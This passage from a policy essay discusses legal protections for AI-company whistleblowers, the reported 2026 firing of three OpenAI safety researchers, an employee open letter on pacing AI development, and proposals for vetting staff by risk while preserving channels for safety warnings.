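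The protection has two large gaps. It covers only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents, so an engineer who discovered a danger while working on data centres might not qualify. It also covers only reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, and not reports to journalists, independent researchers or the public.

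The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover contractors as well as employees and stop companies from making workers sign away its protections. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will have to be reintroduced.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act (2002) also protects employees of publicly traded companies, including AI companies, who report suspected fraud against shareholders. Anthropic's staff gained this protection when the company went public in November 2026, so an employee who believed the company had misled investors about a dangerous model could report that to a federal agency. But a company that honestly discloses a danger in its securities filings hasn't defrauded its shareholders, however large the danger is.

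### Three dismissals

In early October 2026, OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside group that investigated the break-in. OpenAI said the three had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

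The three give a different account. Korbak says the company told him, only verbally, that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, and that this communication was his job. Wang says she was accused of opening an executive's email, using access that the company had given her for recruiting and hadn't removed when she asked. All three deny leaking to the press. In a joint letter, they wrote that colleagues were now "afraid to speak", as Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. Huxiu cites press reports that the company's investigators had looked through the three workers' personal phones and found that the workers had exchanged disappearing messages with an outside safety researcher.

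OpenAI hasn't published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell who is right. A spy might use disappearing messages, but so might a worker who wanted to discuss a safety problem without her employer reading it. Even if Korbak is right about why he lost his job, SB 53 might not help him, because METR isn't a government authority.

The three also feared that OpenAI would use the firings to shut out independent evaluators. That hasn't happened so far, and in November OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with METR and three other groups to work inside the company. But a colleague deciding whether to be frank with METR may pay more attention to what happened to Korbak than to these agreements.

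### A letter with 1,100 names

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Existing confidentiality agreements evidently didn't stop them from signing. California forbids employers to control their workers' political activities, which probably protects many of the signatories.

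Government secrecy rules could have stopped some of them from signing. Asking for a policy reveals no secrets, but someone with a duty like Snepp's would have had to submit the letter for review before signing. If the review took 30 days, the letter might have appeared without her signature. Someone with an ordinary clearance wouldn't have needed permission, but could have worried that an official would hold the letter against her. After *Egan*, no court was likely to examine the official's reasons. The letter carried weight partly because so many people who build AI had signed it, and it would have been much easier to dismiss with only 50 names.

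Fewer people speaking up could also make a catastrophe more likely. Suppose that 20 employees know about a dangerous flaw, and each has a 10% chance of warning someone outside the project. If they decide independently, there is a 12% chance that nobody does. If a secrecy rule halves each person's chance of speaking, the chance of silence rises to 36%. If the company lets only five people know about the flaw, it rises to 59%. (Real employees influence one another, so a single dismissal could affect all 20 decisions.)

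Defenders of secrecy can reply that insiders are sometimes wrong, and that a leak meant as a warning can help an attacker. Someone who published a detailed account of how to steal a model's weights, to show how poor the security was, could cause the theft she feared. A spy could also pose as a whistleblower. These are good reasons to control where a warning goes first, but they don't justify preventing it. Spying is also easier to deter if honest employees have a safe way to report what they see.

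Silencing staff can weaken security. In 2023, Aschenbrenner wrote to OpenAI's board to warn that the company was doing too little to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him the following year for allegedly leaking information. According to Huxiu, he says the decision was political. Whatever the reason, he and the people who spoke to Reuters had warned about the kind of weakness that insider-threat programmes are meant to fix.

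### Choosing the job

The simplest defence of vetting is that the staff agreed to it. Nobody has to work at a leading AI company, and those who do are very well paid and could mostly find other work easily, so their consent means much more than a user's click on a chatbot's terms of service. An applicant who reads a clear description of the monitoring and takes the job can hardly complain that the company logs what she does with its weights. Her salary is also the kind of compensation Nozick had in mind.

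The argument is weaker for rules introduced after someone is hired. By the time a company announces new monitoring, an engineer may have moved her family and earned shares that she can't yet sell. If she is on an H-1B, the usual visa for skilled foreign workers, she generally has 60 days after losing her job to find another sponsor or leave the country. OpenAI exploited this kind of dependence in its 2024 terms by threatening to take back what people had already earned. If the state made every leading developer impose the same vetting, she couldn't escape it by changing employers, just as users can't avoid screening that every provider carries out. European regulators generally doubt that employees can freely consent to monitoring, largely because they depend on their employers.

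A worker's consent also can't cover other people. Applicants for a clearance have to give information about their parents, former partners and foreign friends, even though those people didn't apply for the job. People also have an interest in hearing about a danger that could kill them, and an employee can't waive that interest for them in return for shares.

Risk justifies vetting AI workers better than consent does. Someone who can copy a dangerous model has unusual power over other people's lives, as a train driver does, and those people may reasonably ask her to accept checks that someone without that power need not. This justifies close vetting for a few people and much less for everyone else. The Supreme Court made a similar distinction in *National Treasury Employees Union v. Von Raab* (1989). It upheld drug tests for customs officers who carried guns or intercepted drugs, but not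 yet for everyone who handled classified material, because the government had included messengers, baggage clerks and an animal caretaker in that group.

### Vetting that leaves room for warnings

Vetting can protect the weights without silencing staff if the checks on each person depend on what they could steal or sabotage. The 50 people who can copy the weights might accept financial checks, logged access and a rule that two of them must approve any transfer. The other 1,950 would need little more than an identity check and ordinary computer security. The company should also check its executives. Ma reports that Jensen Huang lost his post as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026 after admitting an affair with a woman suspected of spying for China, which denies any espionage. Nvidia's board doesn't believe that she obtained company secrets, but a programme that monitored only engineers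 would have missed the relationship.

The grounds for refusing or removing someone should be public and concern conduct, such as hiding a foreign payment, rather than birthplace or opinions about AI. Anyone who loses access should get reasons and a hearing before someone outside the security team. If the decision rests on secret evidence, a lawyer with a security clearance should be able to challenge it. Congress would have to authorize outside review of government clearance decisions, because *Egan* left the merits of those decisions almost entirely to the agencies.

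Secrecy rules should cover weights, training methods and instructions for attacks, but not the fact that a model failed a safety test or an employee's opinion that development is too fast. A company could then keep the weights on a few machines while letting many employees see the test results. If employees must submit their writing for review, the reviewer should have a short deadline, after which the employees may publish.

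Every employee and contractor needs someone outside the company who can lawfully hear a confidential warning and has the power to act on it. Embedded evaluators such as METR could receive warnings if the law protected the people who spoke to them, but they can't order a company to stop, so a regulator would also need to be able to hear the same evidence. Going public should be lawful as a last resort. The European Union's whistleblower directive (2019) already protects people who publicly report certain breaches of EU law when they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger. Whenever a company dismisses someone who investigates its safety failures, an outside reviewer should see the evidence, including any the company has good reason to keep confidential.
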